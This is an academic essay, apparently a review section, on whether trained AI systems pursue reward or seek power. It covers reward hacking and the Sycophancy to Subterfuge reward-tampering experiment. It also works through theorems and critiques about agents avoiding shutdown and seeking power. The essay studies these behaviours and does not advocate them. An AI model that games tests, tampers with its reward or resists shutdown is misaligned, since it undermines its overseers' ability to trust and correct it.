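Language models often find unintended ways to score well. For example, a model may write code that passes the tests it expects without solving the problem. Researchers call this "reward hacking", and some readers took it as evidence against Turner's essay. He has since replied that the term covers both specification gaming, in which a system finds an unintended solution that earns a high reward, and reward optimisation, in which it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake. He says his essay concerned only reward optimisation, and that almost all the reward hacking researchers have observed in language models is specification gaming.

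A system whose goal is reward and one without that goal can produce the same bad code, so the code alone doesn't show which kind we have. An update after a high score strengthens whatever produced the code, which could be a habit of taking shortcuts rather than a goal of getting reward.

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an Anthropic experiment, tested tampering more directly. Researchers trained Claude in a way meant to lead it gradually towards changing its own reward function, then gave it a chance to do so. Claude tampered in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials, which Turner counts in his favour. The result is good evidence that this training did not produce a model that tampers whenever it can. It is weaker evidence about the model's goals, because a model that valued reward might also leave the reward function alone if it expected to be caught or did not recognise the opportunity. The few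 cases of tampering could equally have come from imitation or confusion.

Turner has also withdrawn his argument that reward could become a system's main goal only if the system began to pursue it early in training, when it would not yet know what reward was. This may be true of a robot trained from scratch, but a language model has read a great deal about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. The model may also have learned from its reading that clever AI systems are supposed to want reward, and may act accordingly. Turner therefore now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, although he still predicts that standard training won't produce it spontaneously.

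He has said he would be proved wrong by a published study showing a system that, more than 70% of the time and in a variety of situations, chooses a higher reward signal over completing its task. The system would have to try to influence the signal itself, and the behaviour would have to come from ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions or examples that encouraged it. A second prediction sets a stricter test, which also requires evidence that the model was not just acting out what it had read about AI.

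Models do sometimes write, while working through a problem, that they want to get a high reward. Turner lists four explanations for this, and each one calls for a different test:

| Why a model might write about getting reward | What a researcher could change | What we should then see |
|---|---|---|
| It uses "reward" to mean doing the task well | Make it choose between the finished task and the reward | It chooses the finished task |
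| It is repeating what it has read about AI systems | Train a similar model without that material | The new model doesn't seek reward |
| It wants reward as a means to something else | Make reward useless for that purpose | It loses interest in reward |
| It values reward for its own sake | Make all three changes | It still chooses reward |

The third row is the hardest to test, because the researcher has to guess what the other purpose is. For example, a model might seek reward during training because it expects training to change its goals if it scores poorly. It should stop seeking reward once it believes training is over, whereas a model that values the signal itself should continue. But a model that wants to look trustworthy may choose the finished task in any test it recognises.

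All of these tests also work only if the model believes it can get the reward without doing the task. Otherwise a model that values the signal and a model that values the task may behave identically, as the signal robot and the outcome robot did when neither could seize the signal.

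## What "most parameters" says about one trained agent

The counting theorem compares what a decision rule does under many parameters, while a test of whether a model values reward examines one trained model. A designer picks one parameter, and training then produces one agent. To predict that agent's behaviour from the theorem, we need some reason to expect its parameter to be in the majority the theorem describes.

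### The stopping game

CharlesRW illustrated the gap with a simple game. At each step, an agent can quit or continue, up to a limit of T steps. It receives a reward only if it quits at one particular step, and there is no discounting. The parameter θ is the number of that step, from 1 to T.

Let T be a million. An optimal agent quits at step 1 only if the reward is there, so it continues under 999,999 of the million parameters. Swapping the reward at step 1 with the reward at any later step redirects the agent from quitting at once to continuing, which makes it 999,999-fold retargetable. Under 999,564 parameters, it continues past step 436. But a designer can make the agent quit at step 436 by putting the reward there, and the number of parameters that would make it continue doesn't make this any harder.

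The agent goes wherever θ puts the reward, which is why most values of θ would take it past step 1. She even depends on this property, because it is also why the agent quits at step 436.

CharlesRW concluded that the theorem describes an ensemble of agents. An agent with a randomly drawn θ would probably continue, but developers don't choose θ at random. His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is meant to concentrate probability on the parameters people like. He added that a sensible selection process shouldn't favour a group of outcomes just because it has many members. A room with a few extra atoms has vastly more possible states than the same room without them, and nobody expects an agent to prefer the room with extra atoms for that reason.

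Elstner agreed with this as a criticism of Turner's theorems, but he thought Krakovna and Kramar (2023) had made a useful improvement in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* by not picking the designer's reward function at random. CharlesRW accepted that their work is more informative about individual agents. He found it more reasonable to model an agent's behaviour in unfamiliar situations as a random draw than to model the designer's choice of reward function that way.

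Even for a θ drawn at random, the number of parameters that favour B doesn't by itself give the share of agents that bring about B. When training gave robots the designer's table with probability 0.6 and a fixed goal of being at the dock otherwise, most tables favoured the rooms, but most robots still went to the dock. A reader of Turner's work proposed a stronger condition that prevents this. Whenever θ makes A more likely than B by some margin, the permuted θ must make B more likely than A by at least the same margin. Then, averaged over an orbit, the agent brings about B at least as often as A. The robots don't meet this condition, because the dock's margin is 1 when the 10 is at the dock, and the rooms' margin after a swap is only 0.2.

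### Goals that agree on the training data

Krakovna and Kramar keep the designer's reward function fixed and vary the learned goal. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, which they represent as a reward function that may differ from the one used in training. The "training-compatible goal set" contains every reward function under which the trained agent's action is the best one in each state it visited during training. For the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin, this set includes one reward function for reaching the coin and another for reaching the end of the level.

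Suppose our delivery robot trained in its old building until it reliably went to the library, and the designer then moves it to a new building. The new landing has a shutdown switch and corridors to four rooms where the robot can stay indefinitely. The robot has never seen any of these rooms or the switched-off state of this building. A goal that makes the library route best in the old building is training-compatible whatever values it gives to these new states. We can therefore rearrange those values and still have a goal that fits all of the robot's training. Some of these goals favour using the switch and others don't.

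The proof compares shutdown with what Krakovna and Kramar call recurrent states, which are states that the agent can keep returning to with probability 1. Each of the four rooms is recurrent because the robot can stay in it. The robot collects the reward for shutdown once, whereas it collects the reward for a room at every step it spends there. To compare the two, we need the room's expected discounted visit count:

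V = expected sum of γᵗ⁻¹ over the steps t at which the agent is in the room

If the robot arrives at step k and then stays, V = γᵏ⁻¹/(1 − γ). Suppose V is greater than 1 for each room we consider, and all rewards are at least 0. The argument has four steps.

1. If shutting down is optimal, the reward for shutdown must be at least V times the reward for the room. It is therefore higher than the reward for the room.
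2. Swap the two rewards. Going to the room now earns V times the larger number, and shutting down earns the smaller number once. Shutting down is no longer optimal.
3. The robot visited neither state in training, so the new goal is still training-compatible.
4. Swaps with two different rooms never produce the same goal. After a swap with the first room, the first room is worth more than the second. After a swap with the second, the reverse is true.

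For example, let γ be 0.9 and let the room be two steps away, so that V is 9. If the goal gives 10 to shutdown, 1 to this room and 0 to everything else, shutting down is worth 10 and going to the room is worth 9 (leaving out a common factor of γ), so the robot shuts down. After the swap, shutting down is worth 1 and going to the room is worth 90.

These steps show that the counting theorem applies, with n equal to the number of reachable recurrent states whose visit count is above 1. Therefore, within each orbit and ignoring ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

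The discount rate determines how many rooms count. A room k steps away has V above 1 when γᵏ⁻¹ + γ is greater than 1, which gives these thresholds:

| Steps to the room | Discount rate needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Any above 0 |
| 2 | Above 0.5 |
| 3 | Above about 0.62 |
| 10 | Above about 0.82 |

Suppose the four rooms are at these distances. At γ = 0.6 only the two nearest count, so the theorem guarantees that two thirds of the goals favour staying on. At γ = 0.9 all four count, and the guaranteed share is four fifths. Krakovna and Kramar prove that V grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so every reachable recurrent state counts once γ is close enough to 1.

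The true share is often higher than the guarantee. If the goal gives 10 to shutdown and 5 to the room two steps away, the room is worth 45 at γ = 0.9, so the robot stays on without any swap. But this result assumes that the shutdown reward arrives only once, whereas Turner and colleagues let an agent collect a terminal state's reward forever. Suppose the new building has just two rooms, and the robot has to change rooms at every step. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 9 and 0 to shutdown and the two rooms. With γ still at 0.9, the robot stays on in all six if the shutdown reward comes once, but shuts down in four of them if the reward keeps coming. Experience in the old building might not determine whether a learned goal rewards being off once or at every step.

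### What the theorem assumes about training

Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and call for work on how likely they are to hold. They assume that the agent learns a goal and that training in effect draws that goal at random from the training-compatible set. They also assume that the environment has finitely many states and actions, that rewards are never negative, that the discount rate is high, and that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it visited in training.

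Some of these matter more than they may seem to. Negative rewards could make shutdown attractive, just as subtracting 20 from every reward made the planner go to the dock. The proof also assumes that the agent acts optimally for its learned goal in a place it has never seen, so it covers competent pursuit of an unintended goal but not ordinary confusion. It also needs a rule for breaking ties, which arise if a goal assigns 0 to every new state.

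Step 3 also needs care. It is safe if nothing the robot could have done during training would have led to the new states. But suppose an unopened door in the old building led to the new one. A goal that gave one of the new rooms an enormous value would have made it best to go through the door. The trained robot didn't go through it, so that goal isn't training-compatible, and a swap could turn a training-compatible goal into one that isn't.

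It also fails if training included the shutdown state. A designer who regularly switches the robot off during training, and rewards it for cooperating, limits the value that a compatible goal can give to shutdown, so she can't freely swap that value with the value of a room. The new building's switch might still lead to a state the robot has never visited, and we would need to know whether the robot treats that state like the old one.

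### When training favours some goals

Uniform selection is the assumption that turns a count of goals into a probability for one agent. The argument needs slightly less than this. It is enough that a goal and its swapped versions are equally likely. Each of the n swaps then turns the goals that favour shutdown into an equally probable group of goals that favour staying on, and these groups don't overlap, so

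P(avoids shutdown) ≥ n × P(shuts down)

Real training has an inductive bias, meaning that it tends to arrive at some solutions and not others that fit the data equally well. Suppose this makes a goal that favours shutdown up to c times as likely as each of its swapped versions. The inequality becomes

P(avoids shutdown) ≥ (n/c) × P(shuts down)

Each of five possible goals gives 10 to a different one of the five new places (shutdown and the four rooms) and 0 to the rest. If the goals are equally likely, the robot shuts down with probability 1/5. If training is 12 times as likely to produce the shutdown goal as any one of the others, the robot shuts down with probability 12/16, or 75%, even though four of the five goals still favour staying on.

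CharlesRW, referring to comments by Turner, thought the theorem no longer held under any nontrivial bias of this kind. But the count still holds, and the probability is still at least one half as long as c is no greater than n. A bias could also strengthen the conclusion. If a robot earned all its training rewards while moving around, training might favour goals that require it to keep running. The objection shows that we can't get the probability from the count without evidence about how training generalises.

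CharlesRW also doubted that the theorem would hold for a reward function represented by a neural network of fixed size, which can't assign values to states independently of one another. Elstner replied that the argument only needs inputs that the agent hasn't seen in training, and that some images will always be unseen because nobody trains on every combination of pixels. CharlesRW found it plausible that a similar theorem would hold. But the proof also requires that the network be able to exchange the values of two unseen states without changing the others, and that training be about equally likely to produce either version. If the new library looks like the old one, a network will probably give it a similar value, and training may be very unlikely to produce the exchanged version.

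He also worried that the result reflects the ratio of recurrent to terminal states, and that adding a thousand terminal states would reverse it. If the agent can't reach the extra states, they don't change the swaps between shutdown and the rooms, although they do add arrangements in which every reachable state has a low value. If the agent can reach them, he is right for some goals. For example, if there are 1,000 ways of being off and four rooms, and only one of these states is given the value 10, then 1,000 arrangements favour being off and four favour a room.

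### Turner's later doubts

Turner came to think that *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* strongly encouraged the mistake of treating reward as what a trained agent optimises, and he added disclaimers to the paper. He thought the 2022 paper with Tadepalli was better in this respect because it discusses utility functions and learned policies. But he was slow to publicise it because he considered the usual worries about utility maximisation subtly misguided and felt that sharing the result would make matters worse.

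He still regarded the later theorem as informative about agents that choose according to how many diamonds or paperclips a decision leads to, and thought it might apply to realistic training processes. His doubt is therefore about inferring a trained network's goal from its designer's reward function. It doesn't affect the result about utility functions, because that result assumes the agent's goal is to maximise its utility function.

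*The Veto Variable* (2026) applies the same caution to Krakovna and Kramar, arguing that their theorem replaces an idealisation about optimal policies with one about training-compatible goals. It also argues that whether frontier models represent shutdown as undesirable is still an open empirical question. Turner's argument applies less directly to their work than to his own, because they allow the learned goal to differ from the training reward and cite his essay as a reason. But they still need the network to have a goal that a reward function can describe, and the robot whose policy consisted of two adjustable numbers had no such goal to permute.

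### Thorstad on designers and nearby agents

Thorstad objects that the power-seeking theorems are "designer-neutral", meaning that they assume almost nothing about the people who build the agents. We want to know what is likely to happen given the choices that designers will make. Knowing only what might happen when nobody exercises judgement, he says, tells us at most that designers should exercise judgement. He accepts that choosing a good reward function could be difficult, but wants an argument for this.

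Thorstad considers two ways to read a claim about "most" permutations. The first is that a single agent is unsure which rewards it faces. A robot might think, for example, that the 10 is probably in the library. Permuting its beliefs would put the 10 at the dock, but the robot acts on the beliefs it has, so the permutation does not affect where it goes. The second is that the designer or the environment could easily have been different, and the agent would then have ended up with permuted values. Thorstad thinks this second reading relies on a low view of what designers can achieve, and that the theorems do not support it.

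How much this objection matters depends on the parameter:

| Parameter | What equal weights would assume | What could make the weights unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's reward function | She is as likely to choose one permutation as another | Her purposes and her testing |
| Learned goal | Training is as likely to produce one compatible permutation as another | Inductive bias |
| Utility function of an unknown agent | We have no information that favours one permutation over another | Anything we find out about how someone built it |

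It is very strong against the first. In the stopping game, for example, a designer who knows which step she wants has no reason to consider the other 999,999. It is weaker against Krakovna and Kramar, because their designer can use as much judgement as she likes in the old building and still leave the values in the new one undetermined.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) extends the objection to learned goals. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had the swapped values, even with different parents and a different upbringing. Adding blackmail and murder to the options raises the share of permutations that favour a crime from one half to three quarters, but makes him hardly any more likely to commit one.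 He makes the same argument about an agent that prefers shutdown to disempowering humanity. He thinks that if it is superintelligent and has even an imperfect capacity for moral learning, the number of harmful alternatives shouldn't sway it.

This is a claim about inductive bias, that training a capable system on reasonable data makes decent values much more likely than their permutations. As evidence, Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that such models understand what is wrong with the plan, but much weaker evidence about what they would do, because a system can understand a moral objection without caring about it. Thorstad himself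 separated moral understanding from moral motivation in 2024, and said that anyone who expects superintelligent agents to lack the motivation has to argue for it. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem doesn't provide that argument, but a model's answers about a hypothetical case don't establish that such agents would have the motivation either.

His other main example is Dreamland. We replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. The agent can move freely among them but never leave. If Dreamland has 1,000 states and the agent's alternative is four rooms where it can stay, Dreamland contains the highest value in 1,000 of every 1,004 arrangements. By the reasoning that led us to expect agents to avoid shutdown, we should now expect them to choose Dreamland.

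Thorstad gives defenders of the theorems two options. They can accept this conclusion, but then designers can deal with the danger by building a Dreamland. Or they can answer that a sophisticated agent would notice that these states are much alike and value them alike. He has sympathy for that answer, but it requires defenders to stop counting states. The log of commands that filled up while an agent was off raised the same problem earlier. A defender could reasonably treat Dreamland as one outcome, provided she can also say which differences between the other outcomes the agent is likely to care about. This problem arises for all three kinds of parameter, because each count depends on how we divide the world into outcomes.

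Thorstad also objects that the theorems support the wrong conclusion. An argument for catastrophe must show that agents would seek so much power that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent can likewise prefer to stay on in a simple choice and still refuse to harm anyone to do so. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that most compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, but they don't show how much an agent would sacrifice to avoid it.

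### Gallow on random desires

Suppose we ignore designers and training and know nothing about an agent's goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires. Her desires assign a number to every way the world could be, so the parameter is a utility function. Gallow asks whether Sia is more likely to choose some acts than others. He considers her biased towards an act if her probability of choosing it from a menu of N acts is above 1/N, which can be well under one half.

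He first proves that if two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. Suppose Sia only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. She has no reason to improve her mind or gather resources, because that would delay the milk. Instrumental convergence concerns what is likely, so this doesn't refute it, but it explains why he needs a probability distribution over desires.

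Gallow finds that Sia tends to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her desires, and acts that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, which are survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology and resources.

To see how the first bias arises, suppose a robot can choose the library for certain, the kitchen for certain, or an even chance of the workshop or the storeroom. Let the utilities of the four rooms be independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The gamble's expected utility is the average of two of these numbers, so it is less likely than a single room's utility to be very high or very low. The best of three options usually has a very high utility, so the gamble is best with probability 7/24, or about 29%, while each certain option is best about 35% of the time. If the robot could choose only between the gamble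 and the library, each would be best half the time.

The bias towards more choices isn't a bias towards power in the ordinary sense. An act that leaves more choices open belongs to more plans, which favours it. But some of those plans leave more to chance, which counts against them, and Gallow doesn't know which effect is larger in a typical decision. He also distinguishes having something from pursuing it. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he won't try to become one because it would take too much time and would probably fail.

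Gallow assumes random desires for the sake of argument, so the ensemble objection applies if the biases he finds are used to predict what a particular trained model will do. He says that an agent trained for a task may well be more likely to want to perform that task than to want something else. He also assumes that the values an agent assigns to different worlds are independent of each other, whereas most agents we know of value similar worlds similarly.

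### Tarsney on when ignorance is enough

Christian Tarsney comes to a more positive conclusion in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. His parameter is also a utility function, but over the final outcomes of a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events. His random agent maximises expected utility, and he assumes only three things about how its utilities are assigned. All permutations of a utility function are equally likely, no region of the space of possible utility functions has probability zero, and the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others.

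In this setting, an agent's power is the range of outcome lotteries it can bring about. Tarsney proves that if one choice makes available every lottery that another does, plus others, a random agent is more likely to take the first. The first choice is never worse for the agent, because its favourite lottery from the smaller set is still available, and under some utility functions it is better. If the first choice expands the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent takes it with probability 1.

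For example, suppose a robot with worn wheels can choose any one of three places to go. It reaches the place it chooses with probability 0.6 and ends up at each of the others with probability 0.2. New wheels would change these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.1. Unless the robot is indifferent between all three places, it prefers to have the new wheels. If its utilities for the places are 10, 5 and 0, its expected utility is 7 with the old wheels and 8.5 with the new ones, so it would accept up to about an 18% chance of ending up in the worst place to get the new wheels.

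Two choices rarely compare so neatly, so Tarsney also lets us permute outcomes before comparing. If one choice's lotteries include a permuted copy of the other's, a random agent is at least as likely to make the first choice. Turner and colleagues proved a similar result about reward functions, but Tarsney's doesn't require rewards that add up over time.

Tarsney also applies his result to survival, where Gallow found no general bias. If a surviving agent could do nothing and get the same lottery it would get by being destroyed, then surviving offers everything that destruction offers, and usually more. They seem to differ over how to describe outcomes. Tarsney assumes, as an idealisation, that an agent doing nothing leads to the same outcomes as a destroyed one, while Gallow lets Sia's desires range over whole worlds, so she may care a great deal whether a world contains her.

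Tarsney then proves that no ranking of choices by power can cover every case and still predict what random agents will do. In a version of his example adapted to our three places, a robot has two choices. It can rule out any one place and have an even chance of each of the others, or it can raise the probability of one place to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. If its utilities for the places are 10, 5 and 0, its expected utility is 7.5 from ruling out the worst place and 7 from favouring the best, so it rules one out. If the middle utility is 2 instead of 5, the figures are 6 and 6.4, so it favours the best place.

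Permuting the utilities doesn't change which choice they favour, because both choices treat the three places alike. All six arrangements of 10, 5 and 0 favour ruling a place out, and all six arrangements of 10, 2 and 0 favour raising a probability. Tarsney explains that an easily pleased agent wants protection from the few bad outcomes, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the few good ones. To predict an agent's choice, we need to know which sort it is likely to be.

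His results predict more when an agent could gain nearly absolute power, that is, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most expected-utility maximisers would want such power unless their prospects were already excellent or they would have to sacrifice a lot to get it. In a world with many powerful agents, where trying to gain power is very risky, his results might predict little about what an agent will do. An agent can also have power in his sense without disadvantaging anyone else. For example, if several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept whatever toppings another suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza.

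Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems are random or nearly random. Such systems might predictably have values that make them unwilling to seek power. He says that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. He adds that it would be most useful to know how likely such an agent is to seek power when it would probably fail and failure would have serious consequences. To calculate that probability, someone would have to justify a particular probability distribution over the agent's possible utility functions.
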